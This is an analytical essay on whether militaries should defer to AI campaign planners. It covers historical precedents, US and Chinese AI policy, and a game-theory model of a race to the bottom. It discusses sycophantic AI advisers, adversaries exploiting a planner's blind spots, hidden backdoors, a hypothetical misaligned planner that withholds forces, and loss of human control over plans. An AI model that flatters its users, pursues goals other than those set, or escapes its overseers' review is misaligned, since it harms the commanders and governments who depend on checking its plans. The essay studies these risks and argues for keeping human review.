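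A military that studies a rival's AI can still copy it. According to CSET, the PLA is also seeking AI that supports command decisions, partly to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The risk of exploitation may therefore do little to slow the spread of AI advisers. It is a stronger argument against giving up independent review, because doing so removes a check that an enemy would otherwise have to defeat.

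Automation bias, lack of practice, and an AI that tells its users what they want to hear would all weaken that check. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that the PLA's newspaper has warned about sycophantic AI. If the general's planner were sycophantic, an enemy who knew what she already believed could fool them both with the same story.

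The island's general could accept most of her planner's advice on where to send the reserve and still keep a few officers to work out how the neighbour might want the planner to respond. These officers need not be better planners than the AI. Someone who second-guessed KataGo's ordinary moves would only make it play worse, but a novice watching for rings of stones could save the game. A second AI could do some of the checking, but the Go results suggest that it may share the first one's weakness even if its design is different.

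## Whether militaries have had to copy their rivals' innovations

A state may not need to copy a rival's better AI planner, even if it finds no weakness in it. The argument for deferring to AI relies on the assumptions that better planning decides wars between peers and that only imitation can offset it. Past military innovations offer tests of both. After 1871, nearly every military power copied the Prussian general staff. This is the closest precedent because the general staff was also a better way of planning campaigns. By contrast, only a few navies ever mastered the aircraft carrier, and most states have done without it.

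### How the Prussian general staff worked

Elderly veterans of Frederick the Great's wars still commanded the Prussian army when Napoleon routed it in 1806. Custom gave many commands to princes and nobles, so the officers who rebuilt the army could not insist on talented generals. Instead, they assigned each commander a specially trained officer to supply whatever ability he lacked. These officers belonged to a general staff, a permanent body that planned campaigns in peacetime. Prussia formally established it in 1814.

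Officers competed by examination to join the Prussian General Staff, and the markers did not know the candidates' names or regiments. Out of several hundred applicants a year, about a hundred started the three-year course at the War Academy and about thirty passed the final test. After two more years on probation, between five and eight joined the staff permanently. Helmuth von Moltke, its chief from 1857, trained the twelve best graduates himself, using war games and cross-country rides in which they solved tactical problems without troops. He also set up sections to study railways, telegraphs and past wars.

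Moltke could send an army a short statement of what he wanted and let its chief of staff work out the details, because his officers had learned to think alike. In the war against France, 17 officers at the king's headquarters, with fewer than 80 clerks, draughtsmen and orderlies, directed armies of 850,000 men.

Some commanders in this system came close to deferring to their chiefs of staff. A chief of staff who disagreed with his general could object in writing and appeal to the next higher headquarters, and few generals persisted when he did. In 1914 the Kaiser put his 32-year-old son in command of an army and told him to do whatever his chief of staff advised. Hans von Seeckt, who had served as both a commander and a chief of staff, wrote that it did not matter which of the two men signed an order.

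Deferring to a better planner often made sense. In Prussia's war against Denmark in 1864, an elderly field marshal ignored Moltke's directives and let the Danish army withdraw, which prolonged the war by several months. Supporters of AI command could fairly cite this as evidence that an army can gain by moving judgment from its commander to a better planner. But Moltke was another officer, and his colleagues could follow his reasoning and his superiors could replace him.

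### What rivals concluded from 1866 and 1870

Before the war with Austria in 1866, Moltke calculated that he could assemble 285,000 men in 25 days over five railway lines, while Austria, with one line, would need 45 days to assemble 200,000. He was right, and the Prussians decisively defeated the Austrians at Königgrätz. Austria's staff was poor, but even a much better staff could not have built four more railway lines in time.

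The French defeat in 1870 owed more to planning. Germany brought 462,000 soldiers to the frontier without serious confusion. France brought 270,000, with another 100,000 straggling behind, mostly reservists who had not reached their units before the units left. In the four years after Königgrätz, Napoleon III's government had urgently tried to reform the army, but the army's senior officers failed to grasp how the Prussian staff worked. This case fits "follow or lose" better than any other in this section, because a great power saw a rival's better planning, failed to copy it and soon lost a war.

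Many foreign officers concluded that the general staff was the main reason Prussia, a smaller and poorer state, had beaten a richer one. They probably gave it too much credit, since other German armies had fought alongside Prussia's, but they acted on that belief. According to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Military Staff* (1911), almost every military power adopted the general staff principle in the last quarter of the nineteenth century, although the arrangements varied.

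| State | When | What it adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | 1867 | A general staff whose chief had direct access to the emperor |
| Japan | 1878 | An independent general staff, then a staff college in 1882 with German instructors |
| Argentina, Brazil and Chile | Late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries | German military practices, with help from foreign training missions |
| Britain | 1906 | A general staff, after the South African War had exposed the lack of professional planning |

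Britain adopted the innovation 35 years after France's defeat. It could wait because it had the world's strongest navy and no land border with a great power. France had neither protection against Prussia, so the innovation was urgent for France and almost optional for Britain.

When Japan copied the Prussian general staff, it imported a political danger along with a military improvement. Its army had followed the French model until Prussia's victory over France changed its leaders' minds. Like the Prussian original, the new general staff was largely free of civilian control, and its chief reported directly to the emperor. A rule of 1900 required the army and navy ministers to be serving officers, so the army could bring down a cabinet by refusing to supply a minister. These political powers did not help the army move troops by rail.

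### What happened in 1914

Germany itself ran into that danger. Its general staff adopted the Schlieffen Plan, under which most of the army would attack France at once, while Russia was still mobilising. The staff did not consult the politicians, although the plan meant invading Belgium, whose neutrality Germany had guaranteed.

In August 1914 the Kaiser, who was supreme commander, proposed sending the army against Russia instead of France. The chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, told him this was unthinkable because the staff could not rewrite thousands of orders in time, and the French would attack a weakly held border long before the Russians arrived. The same staff had written the plans, so the Kaiser had nobody else to ask for a different one. Officers had drawn up the schedule for speed, but it had in effect settled the strategic question of which country Germany would attack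 first.

An AI planner might have helped the Kaiser answer one of Moltke's two objections, because software that drafts a plan in a minute could rewrite thousands of orders overnight. But new orders would not have moved the trains, depots and reservists already in place for the old plan. The Kaiser's main mistake was waiting until the crisis to ask for a choice.

The plan failed anyway, partly because horse-drawn wagons could not supply troops far from the railways. German staff work remained better than its enemies' for much of the First World War. In the spring of 1918 it produced a series of tactical successes, but each used up men while American troops were arriving in France to reinforce the Allies. By November the army with the most admired planners in the world had lost a long war to a coalition with more men and supplies, which fits poorly with the premise that better planning decides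 wars between peers.

### How Britain lost its lead in aircraft carriers

Britain came out of the First World War far ahead of Japan and the United States in the number and quality of its carriers. British designs heavily influenced the first American carrier plans, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. But Tsukamoto's *Naval Air Operation* describes British carriers and aircraft as obsolete by the start of the Second World War.

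Much of the damage came from a reorganisation in 1918, when Britain merged its army and navy flying services into the Royal Air Force (RAF) and the navy gave up 55,000 people and 2,500 aircraft. Van Tol (1997), an American naval officer, points out in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* that the men who had experimented with attacks from carriers were among those transferred. In the RAF, promotion depended on believing in strategic bombing. The officers who stayed in the navy mainly wanted aircraft to spot for battleships' guns, and they seldom questioned this view.

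Britain also still had early carriers, built before anyone knew what a carrier needed, and it lacked the money to replace them. Tsukamoto adds that the Washington naval treaty let Japan and the United States convert big warships into carriers, while Britain had to keep using its old ones. Some of the neglect was reasonable, because Britain had to prepare for war with Germany and Italy as well as Japan, and after the air raids of the First World War it could not spend its whole aviation budget on naval aviation.

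The US Navy worked out how to use carriers before it had many. Games at the Naval War College suggested that the side that struck first, with the most aircraft in the air, would usually win. In 1925 the captain who headed the college's tactics department took command of the experimental carrier *Langley* and found ways to launch and land more planes. A law that reserved command of carriers for aviators gave ambitious officers a reason to become aviators. But van Tol dates the mature idea of carriers as an independent striking force to 1944, so for most of the interwar period a foreign navy would have had no finished model to copy.

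The Royal Navy won back control of its aircraft in 1937 and took them over in May 1939. *The Dawn of Carrier Strike*, a history of the struggle, credits the navy with progress in carrier doctrine despite its lack of resources. But *Naval Aviation Development in World War II* (Lockhart 2018) describes how, by 1945, most of the aircraft in the British Pacific Fleet were American, and the fleet served as a single task force within the US Pacific Fleet. Britain had fallen behind in a decisive weapon but still finished on the winning side because an ally supplied what it lacked.

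Other states have struggled to copy carrier warfare because launching and recovering aircraft while coordinating with a whole fleet is very hard to learn, even for a navy that can buy the ship. The political scientist Michael Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed, and that China was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work.

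### Fear of rivals and the ability to change

Political scientists have two main explanations for this uneven record. One, which Kenneth Waltz emphasised, is fear. States compete with no higher authority to protect them, so they imitate the most capable power. In a passage that Tsukamoto quotes, Waltz wrote that their weapons and even their strategies "begin to look much the same over the world". *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (Resende-Santos, 2007) extends this theory to whole military systems.

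His South American cases show that countries may copy a leading military power even when it doesn't threaten them. A review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009) credits him with showing that Argentina, Brazil and Chile copied Germany largely because each feared the other two. An AI planner that proved effective for a great power might likewise spread to smaller countries that feared each other, even if the great power didn't threaten them.

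Horowitz emphasises militaries' ability to adopt an innovation. Under his adoption-capacity theory, an innovation spreads slowly if it costs a lot or forces a military to reorganise. Old organisations with a narrow idea of their purpose and little money for experiments have the most trouble reorganising. Aircraft carriers require both heavy spending and major reorganisation. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require much less reorganisation, while suicide bombing requires major reorganisation but little money. Expensive innovations tend to favour states that are already strong, and when an innovation requires deep reorganisation, the first state to manage it keeps its lead for longer.

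A *Book Review* of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, in the Yale Review of International Studies, reasonably objects that Horowitz defines organisational ability so loosely that it could be inferred from success, which would make the theory circular, and that he sets the standard for adopting aircraft carriers so high that France, which operates one, doesn't meet it. The theory also leaves out how badly a state wants the innovation. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies.

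Fear of rivals explains which militaries try to copy an innovation better than it explains which ones succeed. France had strong reasons to copy Prussia before 1870 but failed to do so. *From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol, 2022) reports that Russia attempted military reform in 1992, 1997 and 2003 without transforming its forces, then succeeded with a reform that began in 2008.

AI planners could spread faster than general staffs or carriers did. Training a powerful model takes a great deal of computing hardware, but Horowitz points out that running the finished model takes much less, and that technology with commercial uses usually spreads quickly. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects AI's general usefulness to limit the advantage of moving first in most areas. Using AI well may still require changes that established militaries resist, including changes to which officers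 have status.

Deferring to AI may require surprisingly little organisational change. Prussia needed decades to train its planners, but a state with weak officers could buy a planning system and obey it. It would still have to train officers if it wanted them to be able to check the system, and either approach would require good data and reliable communications. Britain's 35 years are therefore a poor guide to how long a government would have to decide about AI.

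### Answers other than imitation

Horowitz's theory allows for responses other than copying. A state can try to counter the innovation, find allies, join the stronger side or stay neutral. Japan built carriers but also tried to counter them, stationing bombers with a combat radius of 650 miles on Pacific islands to attack American fleets. Bombers of this kind sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya.

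Nuclear deterrence looks like the strongest defence against a much better planner, since winning a campaign is worth little if the loser can destroy the winner's cities. North Korea's nuclear weapons protect it against far stronger militaries. But deterrence works poorly against limited attacks. If the island republic had nuclear weapons, its neighbour might doubt that it would use them to break a blockade. Deterrence would also fail if the planner could find and destroy all the weapons before the defender launched them. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains differing views on whether artificial general intelligence would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

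Defences can make even a well-planned attack too costly. Horowitz's example is the machine gun, which helped attackers when only they had it. Once both sides had it, machine guns and barbed wire helped produce the stalemate of the First World War. A good planner will look for a way round strong defences, as the Germans did in 1940 when they bypassed the strongest French fortifications. Defences are therefore most useful where geography leaves the attacker few routes. The republic can mine its few good landing beaches, but that won't stop a blockade.

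South Korea relied on an ally, giving up its nuclear programme after the United States extended its own nuclear protection. An ally is no help if it stays out of the war, or if an enemy with better planning wins before it arrives. Relying on an ally can also mean deferring to the ally's AI. If the republic's forces fought under an ally's command, as the British Pacific Fleet did in 1945, and the ally followed an AI's plans, the republic would be following the plans of an AI that it had not chosen and could not inspect.

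A weaker force can also scatter and hide, as Serbia's ground forces did during the bombing of 1999. Dispersal keeps an army alive but may not achieve anything else, because scattered units are hard to gather for a counterattack. It would fail more often against an enemy whose software can find hidden vehicles in satellite images.

The remaining option is to make the war last, as Germany's enemies did after 1914. If better planning made each of the neighbour's brigades worth one and a half of its opponents', a coalition with twice as many brigades would still be stronger, provided it survived long enough to assemble them. A large enough planning advantage would reverse this, as would a planner equally good at running a war economy. The republic is small, close to its enemy and dependent on imported fuel, so it could last only if allies kept its ports open.

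Most of these responses require time or distance. A state with a long land border, no nuclear weapons and no dependable ally would be least able to refuse to copy a rival, and its position might be closer to that of France in 1870 than to Britain's.

### How often "follow or lose" has been true

The phrase fits industrialisation better than it fits most weapons. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but grew by only 7 percent in Russia. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Societies that industrialised late often lost, over several generations. If AI changes economies as deeply, a country that rejects it altogether could lose in the same way. But a country could use AI throughout its factories, laboratories and supply depots and still have its generals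 decide where to fight.

An innovation can spread widely even when militaries don't need to copy it. Scharre writes that Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared French work on it, and that gas increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage. When innovations did confer an advantage, the need for them still varied. The general staff was close to essential for continental armies but much less urgent for Britain, and aircraft carriers were essential for fighting across the Pacific but irrelevant to many other wars. So only some states had to copy certain innovations or lose, usually states whose enemies could reach them quickly.

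Even states that had to copy a rival's innovation had some choice about which parts to copy. In 1870 France needed a general staff as good as Prussia's under Moltke, but having one did not require the government to lose control of its war plan, as the German government had by 1914. Similarly, a government that feared a rival's AI planner could acquire one and still keep officers with the time and authority to change the plans it produced.

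## Whether the United States and China are racing to defer

The last premise of the argument for deferring to AI is that states see the advantage and cannot trust one another to hold back. The United States and China are the obvious test. People often say the two are racing, which may mean that both are spending heavily on military AI, rushing to put it into use, or giving up human judgment. American spending is rising steeply, and both militaries are seeking AI planning tools. But neither has announced that AI will decide strategy, and official texts in both countries state that commanders will.

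### The American strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, sent senior commanders an AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He told the whole military to become "AI-first" and wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He also told commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

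The memo does not define alignment. AI researchers generally use the word for how closely a system pursues what people want from it. An AI planner told to hold the capital with few losses would be misaligned if it saved the brigades by keeping them out of the battle. The memo ranks the two risks without distinguishing between kinds of system. A military could sensibly accept slight misalignment in a supply program, which might waste some fuel, but not in a campaign planner, which might lose the war.

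Most of the memo is about removing obstacles. It calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. It sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law, and it lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

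The memo does not order commanders to accept an AI's plan, but some of its rules would make independent judgment harder to maintain. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review, so a general who wanted her staff to practise planning without it might have to defend the expense. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. Frequent updates would also force officers who had spent months learning where one model goes wrong to start again with its replacement, though the updates have a military benefit because they are meant to arrive faster than an enemy can adapt.

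The memo also requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". The government later refused Anthropic's request for assurances that the military would not use the company's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Good Morning America (2026) reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed a bill that would set similar limits and reserve nuclear decisions for the president.

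### What Agent Network leaves to commanders

Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, comes closest to using AI for military strategy. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. According to the January memo, the project's agents would support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

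The project launched in June 2026 with the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". They do not select or strike targets on their own, and commanders "remain in charge of every decision". The announcement does not mention campaign planning. Its most specific promise, from the Pentagon's AI chief Cameron Stanley, is to keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision.

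On paper, Agent Network drafts options and people choose, which is well short of deference. But a system that monitors everything continuously also influences when a commander has to choose. The island republic's general used to ask her staff for options when she thought a decision was near. With agents like these, she may first learn of a problem when three options for handling it appear on her screen. Annett and Giordano (2026) similarly argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time an AI asks a person to approve a strike, it is far too late in the process for that approval to keep humans in control.

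Supervising the agents may also be difficult. An intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The official does not work on Agent Network and was describing the many agents that offices across the department are starting to use.

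Other parts of the military are trying similar tools. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (July 2026) reported an experiment in California with COA-GPT, software that supports battlefield planning. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to test a smaller headquarters in which AI produces much of the information, while people still coordinate it and answer for the result. They warn that cutting too much expertise would make the headquarters fragile. It could also leave nobody able to write a different plan.

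### What Chinese officers write about AI command

The PLA, China's military, calls its AI programme *intelligentization*. Xi Jinping presents it as the third stage of modernisation. The first, mechanisation, gave the PLA modern weapons, and the second, informatisation, connected them through data. AI is supposed to use that data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 articles published in PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. It reports that most of this writing concerns faster kill chains and better logistics. Professor Fu Wanjuan of China's National University of Defense Technology writes of creating "a new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. The RAND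 researchers caution that journal articles may not reflect what PLA units do.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for software to forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media. Others were for help with allocating resources and setting military objectives, which are matters of strategic judgment. At least one was for a tool to help operational commanders plan responses to major international events. But these were requests for decision support, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. They show that the PLA is experimenting with AI advice, but they don't establish that its generals defer to it.

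In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) finds that PLA researchers see AI command of the battlefield as the next development, but a distant one. They hope better simulations will train troops who have never fought a war and supply data for an eventual "command brain". In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University, a civilian university, used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations automatically.

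Chinese military writers in the RAND review worry about scarce data, weak algorithms, hidden backdoors and commanders who do not understand AI. They also warn that "information cocoons", the Chinese equivalent of filter bubbles, could become a new source of bad decisions. The reviewers found little about escalation or AI acting outside human control, two of the main worries in Western writing. PLA writers may be overlooking these risks, or may discuss them only in private.

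The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, regularly publishes articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or the responsibility for it, when AI is involved. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. The newspaper's AI coverage as a whole grew from 967 articles to 2,513, so their share rose only from about 5 to 6 percent. The usual reason given is that a machine cannot bear responsibility for a war. Lim points out that *PLA Daily* speaks for the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, so his counts show what the institution is willing to endorse, not what its officers believe.

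Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the serving and former Chinese officers he talks to are also sceptical of AI and want humans to supervise it, sometimes using a phrase that translates as "above the loop". Some people in Washington, by contrast, expect China to automate more because an authoritarian government doesn't trust its people. Scharre worries more that the PLA might field unreliable systems because it feels behind, or because Xi has ordered it to.

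Evidence about Russia is thinner and mostly concerns weapons. For example, *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) draws on strike data from the Lancet, a Russian attack drone. The data can help show how Russia improves its weapons in combat, but not whether AI plans its campaigns.

### Whether a party that distrusts its officers would trust a machine

Xi has more reason than most leaders to want an alternative to his generals. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department and was responsible for operational planning. Only two of the commission's seven seats are now filled, one by Xi and the other by a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

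Lim argues that the purges and the investment in AI are connected. Xi distrusts his commanders, and he may hope that machines can make up for the ones he has removed. Nouwens thinks continued corruption could lead the party to seek AI command as a way to bypass disloyal officers. A program belongs to no faction and cannot take a bribe. Xi has not publicly confirmed this motive, and Lim says only that AI "may" be Xi's wager.

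Xi would still depend on people he distrusts, because officers and engineers would build the machine, maintain it and supply much of its data. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may also exaggerate how ready their units are, and software that plans from their reports would repeat the exaggeration. The Central Military Commission evidently knows that officers exaggerate, because regulations it issued in late 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". Lim found well over a hundred *PLA Daily* articles on AI and the quality of data, but none that linked false reporting under political pressure to the performance of military AI. He notes that the newspaper could hardly blame Xi's campaign in print, so the lack of such articles doesn't show that officers have missed the problem.

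False reports from officers would harm some AI systems more than others. Software that finds ships in satellite images depends little on what officers report. A campaign-planning system is more exposed because it relies on their reports of which brigades can fight and how much fuel they have.

A party that wants control of its army also has a reason not to defer to AI, because letting AI choose the aims of a war would give up the decision the party most wants to keep. Xi could more safely use AI to watch his officers, check their reports against satellite images and send orders that bypass them. Those uses would move judgment from the officers to Xi rather than to AI.

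Xi might still end up deferring to AI without intending to. He has little military experience, and without a strong staff to review the software's plans, he could reject a plan but would struggle to tell whether it was sound. He could insist on taking Taiwan within a month but have no way to judge whether the AI's plan would achieve that. He would then be deferring to the AI because his distrust of officers had led him to remove the people who could check it, even if he trusted the AI no more than he had trusted them.

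### Arms race or contest of adoption

Scharre has long objected to the phrase "AI arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two or more countries raise their military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other, not for domestic reasons. Normal growth is 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent.

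AI has been a small part of the Pentagon's budget. Bloomberg Government estimated the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In his December 2025 interview, Scharre used a figure of about 1 percent and said that this was "not even a priority".

The newer figures are much larger, although they cover more than AI:

| US budget request | Amount | Share of total request |
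|---|---|---|
| 2026: AI and autonomy | $13.4 billion | 1.3% |
| 2027: autonomy, drones and contested logistics | $53.6 billion | 3.6% |
| 2027: AI supercomputers and data centres | $29.5 billion | 2.0% |

The 2026 figure comes from CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025), and the others come from DefenseScoop (2026) and DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The Pentagon's total request grew by almost half, from $1.01 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, though $350 billion of that depends on a separate bill. If Congress approved it all, American spending would easily pass Wallace's threshold for growth. His definition also requires a rival to do the same, and comparable figures for China's military AI do not exist.

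Global estimates are no more reliable. Mishra and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 billion for the world's military AI spending in 2022, which is less than Bloomberg Government had counted for the United States alone two years earlier. The two figures must cover different things.

Budgets are also a poor guide to deference. About 70 percent of the 2026 request for AI and autonomy was for aerial drones. Planning software costs far less than drones, so a government could defer to AI on strategy without visibly changing its spending.

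Scharre prefers to call the rivalry a contest to adopt AI. He estimates that American AI companies lead Chinese ones by perhaps six to twelve months, while the US military is at least five years behind both in using what they make. A small lead in developing AI therefore matters much less than how quickly a military learns to use it. Scharre (2026) argued in March that bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change, rather than worries about ethics, hold back the Pentagon.

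His five-year estimate already looks too high for some uses, given how heavily American forces relied on AI in the war on Iran. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are also working to set up a new command that Hegseth proposed in October. The race to adopt AI has clearly sped up, but a military can win it while its commanders still judge every plan.

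### The missile gap and the sellers of AI

A country can feel pressure to keep up simply because it believes its rival is ahead. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, American forecasters predicted he would have hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet launch sites, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

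A *deference gap* could develop the same way. An American official might read the PLA's requests for software that helps set objectives, conclude that China will soon let AI command, and cut the time his own staffs spend reviewing plans. Chinese analysts are reading American documents too. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says the Pentagon is building an enduring system for generating military AI capabilities, and describes Agent Network as a tool for campaign planning. If Chinese planners concluded that American commanders would stop checking the plans, they would feel the same pressure. Scharre calls this kind of situation a *security dilemma*, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe. He advises governments not to talk of an "AI arms race" because such talk may encourage rivals to cut corners.

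Some critics say the people who profit from military AI exaggerate the threat. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, call AI a "PR instrument" that the Pentagon uses to get more public money. They say supporters of military AI present haste as necessary to stay ahead of China.

Some of the people warning about China also sell AI to the military, including Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir. In 2024 he published an essay declaring a "state of undeclared emergency" and calling for faster adoption and less regulation, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, quotes his view that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China. Palantir builds Maven and helped build Agent Network. Its revenue from the US government reached $570 million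 in the last quarter of 2025, 66 percent more than a year earlier, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CTO* (2026) tells investors that higher defence spending would directly benefit the company.

Scale AI, which helped CSIS test how language models handle nuclear crises, also sells AI agents to the military. In a paper promoting them, the company writes that such systems "deliver every option" before the enemy has acted. No planner can deliver every option in a war, and a general who believed the claim would have less reason to look for options the software missed.

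Sankar could be right about China and also benefit financially from saying so. Probasco and her co-authors, who do not sell military software, found thousands of Chinese requests for military AI. Those requests support the claim that China wants better AI tools, but not the further claim that China is about to stop judging what the tools produce. Only that further claim would give the United States a reason to defer in response.

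### Signs of real deference

Satellites could disprove the missile gap because missiles need launch sites, but they cannot show whether a military staff has stopped reading the plans AI writes for it. Outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs, most of which would be weak evidence on their own.

| Where to look | Signs of adoption | Signs of deference |
|---|---|---|
| Planning staffs | Fewer officers, who can still write a rival plan | Too few officers, or too little practice, to write one |
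| Software requests | Tools that compare options for a commander | Tools that send out orders unless somebody objects |
| Exercises | Staffs sometimes plan without AI | Every staff starts from the AI's plan |
| Tests with faulty plans | Officers catch most of the faults | Officers approve the plans anyway |
| Senior posts | Experienced planners fill them | Posts stay empty while AI takes over the work |

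China already shows part of the last sign, since the top job in its Joint Staff Department is vacant, but the purges are enough to explain the vacancy. In the United States, Hegseth's memo calls for monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy and complete their work, and for measures of how much people use AI systems. It does not require data on how often commanders change an AI's plan, or whether they would notice a bad one.

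In a war, the most revealing sign of whether a government has deferred to AI may be whether it still controls its aims. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change those goals later. They add that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A government would still be in charge of its strategy if it could change the campaign's aim halfway through and had officers who could tell whether the new plan served the new aim.

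## When competition becomes a race to the bottom

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each side gives up a safeguard to avoid falling behind, and all end up worse off than if they had all kept it. Here the safeguard is human judgment over campaign plans. Whether rivalry leads to such a race depends on how much a state gains by deferring to AI, how dangerous deferring is, and how the state expects its rival to behave. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how these factors combine.

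### Two equal states and a prize of 100

Suppose two equally strong states compete for something worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to defer to its AI planner or hold back. A state that holds back may still use AI, but its officers keep the time and authority to change its plans. Deferring multiplies a state's strength by *a*, and a state's chance of winning is its share of the two states' combined strength.

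Deferring also risks a disaster that would hurt both sides, such as an accidental war or fighting that neither government can stop. Each state that defers adds an expected loss of *k* to both sides, where *k* is the added chance of disaster multiplied by the loss each side would suffer. If one state's deference adds a 2.5 percent chance of a disaster with a loss of 200 for each side, *k* is 5.

Suppose *a* is 1.5 and *k* is 5. If neither state defers, each has an even chance of winning the prize and an expected payoff of 50. If only one defers, it wins 60 percent of the time and its expected payoff is 60 − 5 = 55, while its rival's is 40 − 5 = 35. If both defer, their advantages cancel out and each again has an even chance, but the two risks together reduce each side's expected payoff by 10, to 40.

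Deferring to AI is therefore a state's *dominant strategy*, its best choice whatever its rival does. It gets 55 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 40 instead of 35 if the rival defers. The rival is in the same position, so both defer and get 40 when both could have had 50 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's dominant strategy leads to a result that both like less than mutual restraint.

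A state that defers counts the 5 it loses to the shared danger and ignores the 5 its rival loses. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their forces, even if it doesn't trust those humans. The example supports this suggestion. A state that holds back loses 15 when its rival defers, 10 because it is less likely to win and 5 because of the shared danger. It would have reason to object to the danger even if the rival's planner were no better than a human staff.

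The trap disappears if the danger is large enough. Deferring alone raises a state's chance of winning from one half to *a*/(*a* + 1), which is worth

100*a*/(*a* + 1) − 50 = 50(*a* − 1)/(*a* + 1).

Catching up with a rival that has already deferred raises a state's chance of winning from 1/(*a* + 1) to one half, which is worth the same as deferring first. Either way, the state loses *k* by deferring. So if *k* is above 50(*a* − 1)/(*a* + 1), each side does best by holding back, whatever the other does. The threshold is 10 when *a* is 1.5, and 25 when *a* is 3. Even a planner that guaranteed victory could not raise it above 50, because a state with an even chance has only another 50 to gain.

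The variable *a* measures only the advantage of deferring over holding back, so it is easy to overestimate by including the advantage of having AI at all. Suppose AI makes a force 1.4 times as strong when officers review its plans, and 1.5 times as strong when they don't. Then *a* is 1.5/1.4, or about 1.07, and the threshold falls from 10 to about 1.7. With *k* at 5, both states would keep their reviewers. If enemies could exploit an unreviewed planner enough to push *a* below 1, deferring would be a mistake even with no risk of disaster.

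### Chicken and the assurance game

In the example so far, deferring adds the same danger whether or not the rival defers. Suppose that when both sides defer, their unsupervised planners react to each other in ways that neither staff foresaw, much as trading programs did in the Flash Crash, and this lowers each side's payoff by another 8, to 32. A state still gains by deferring if its rival holds back, but if its rival defers, it does better to hold back and get 35.

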